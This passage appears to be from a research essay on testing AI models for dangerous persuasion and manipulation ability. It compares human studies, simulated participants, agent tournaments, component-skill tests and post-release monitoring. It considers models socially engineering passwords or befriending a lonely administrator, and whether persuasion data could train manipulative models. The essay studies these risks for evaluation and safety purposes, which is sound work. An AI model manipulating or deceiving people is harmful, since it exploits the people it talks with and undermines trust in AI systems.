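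The harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks need checking too. Vaccaro and colleagues propose rating tasks on features such as expertise, time and social engineering, then testing whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. This is sensible, but researchers can check it only on tasks they are allowed to run. They would still have to rely partly on judgment to decide whether getting a code word from a stranger predicts getting a password from a bank employee.

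Contests against skilled professionals make a threshold easier to understand, because "more persuasive than champion debaters" is clearer than a shift of 12.9 points. The experts are expensive and hard to find, but a company could record their results once and compare several generations of models with them, recruiting only new listeners each time. It would have to retest the experts occasionally, because listeners may become warier as they get used to AI. Choosing the contest is a bigger problem, because debaters are the wrong comparison for a model that might befriend a lonely system administrator, and a contest against professional con artists would be hard to arrange.

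### Simulated people

Replacing participants with language models would remove most of the cost and many of the ethical problems, but the evidence that it works is mixed and mostly discouraging. Pohl and colleagues had six models play the parts of their 391 participants, using each person's demographic details and personality scores. When the models were also given a person's real starting opinion, five of the six showed no overall bias in predicting the final one. Their predictions were still off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. The simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts, and the models couldn't predict which comments people would find convincing. Without the real starting opinions, the simulations failed altogether.

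Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found a more basic problem with simulated people, which is that repetition alone can persuade them. The study included a "persuader" that only repeated that the claim was true or false. It ranked second of six against a plain simulated person, ahead of four leading AI models, and first against one that had been given a map of related beliefs. In one case, it moved a simulated person's belief from 3% to 92%.

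Moore and colleagues then built a simulator that keeps track of several connected beliefs and updates them by fixed rules after each message. For example, someone's view that social media makes people stupid might depend on whether they think short videos damage attention. Repetition came last against this simulator. The new simulator's conversations scored 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for the plain simulator. However, those scores came from a language model, and the new simulator was only slightly better than the plain one at reproducing particular people's opinions.

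*Ψ-Bench* (2026) is more encouraging, because a persuader received similar scores in conversations with real participants and with simulated clients based on those participants' descriptions of themselves. But a language model judged these conversations too, and Chen and colleagues' results give reason to doubt such judges. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that simulations may get the direction of an effect right but not its strength. This is a serious weakness for safety testing, because whether a model crosses a threshold depends on how strong the effect is.

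Simulated people could still be useful for screening. An evaluator might try hundreds of prompts on them and test the best five on real people, which would partly solve the problem of weak elicitation. The evaluator should also include a persuader that only repeats itself, and discard any simulator that this persuader convinces.

### Tournaments and component skills

Tournaments among agents need no human participants, but they can be expensive. Plomecka and colleagues' ranking covers 39 models and 147,015 matches, and cost $1.438 million. Adding 16 new models cost $639,100, or about $40,000 each, which is more than ten times the participant pay in the 392-person example. Poker accounts for almost three quarters of the total spending. A scheduler that stops arranging matches between two models once it is fairly clear which is better cut the cost by about 62%, compared with playing the full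 number of matches for every pair.

A tournament like this can quickly show that a new model has overtaken the old ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads by 63 points, so it should beat the second-placed model about 59% of the time. But the tournament doesn't measure whether Carbon could bargain better than a lawyer. Half of the ten games are board games with no hidden information, every game has equal weight, and none requires rivals to form an alliance. Plomecka and colleagues want more games with several parties and mixed motives. Adding human players of known skill would help even more, since we could then compare models with people as well as with each other.

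Another approach is to test component skills separately. If a plan requires hacking, planning and deceit, and a model is bad at one of them, a company might argue that the model can't carry out the plan. This argument is strong when the model clearly lacks a skill that every route to the harm requires. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails every component test might learn what it lacks while doing the task, so the argument is weak when the model nearly has the skill.

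The failures may also have a common cause, such as poor instructions. Suppose a plan has three independent steps and a model succeeds at each 5% of the time. Its chance of completing the plan is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If better instructions raise each success rate to 71%, as they did in GPT-4 Turbo's hacking test, the chance becomes 0.71³, or more than one in three. Multiplying three low scores can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

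### Learning from real use

Monitoring is the only one of these methods that observes people who have something real at stake. It could also improve the next round of tests, because evaluators could copy the methods that fraudsters used. But it comes too late to inform the release decision. A limited release, in which a company gives a model to a few thousand closely watched users, would catch some problems earlier, though probably not those that take months to develop or depend on a particular victim.

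A company could learn more by secretly making its chatbot more persuasive for some users than for others, but asking volunteers for permission would be better. Facebook ran a similar experiment, altering what users saw to study how emotions spread, and researchers interviewed by Bo and colleagues cited it as an ethical failure. However, people who know they are in such a study may be more careful.

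Since the stronger tests are slow, a company would do best to combine them with the faster, weaker ones. It could run simulations, games and component tests on every model, and keep a panel of volunteers and a set of professional scores ready for any model that did unusually well. The study with volunteers could start on a nearly finished version, which would save time but might miss changes made in the final stage of training.

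### Could the tests teach models to manipulate?

Testing a model doesn't by itself change it, but the test becomes dangerous if someone uses it for training, and there is good evidence that this could work. In the *Science* experiments, a small model became about 50% more persuasive when a second model, trained on records of persuasive conversations, chose its replies. Any large human study produces the same kind of data, because it records what was said and whether it worked.

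Improving the tests carries some risk, since Moore and colleagues acknowledge that faithful simulators could help people "optimize more effective manipulation". A model trained against a bad simulator might learn only to repeat itself, but a con artist could practice effectively on one that responds as people do. Training a model to manipulate in order to find its limits is riskier still, because it creates the ability the company is worried about.

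Sabour and colleagues considered whether their findings could help manipulators, and decided that the duty to expose the weakness outweighed the risk. Their results partly support this decision. Agents given a list of established psychological tactics did no better overall than agents with only a hidden aim, so publishing such a list would help manipulators little. Accurate simulators and transcripts with outcomes would help them much more. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes keep sensitive study plans in repositories with restricted access, and the same arrangement would suit this material. Developers would also need to keep it out of training data and delete any model they had trained to manipulate. Giving up safety tests would leave evaluators knowing less without preventing such training, because a company that wants a more persuasive sales agent can collect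 the same kind of data from its own customers.
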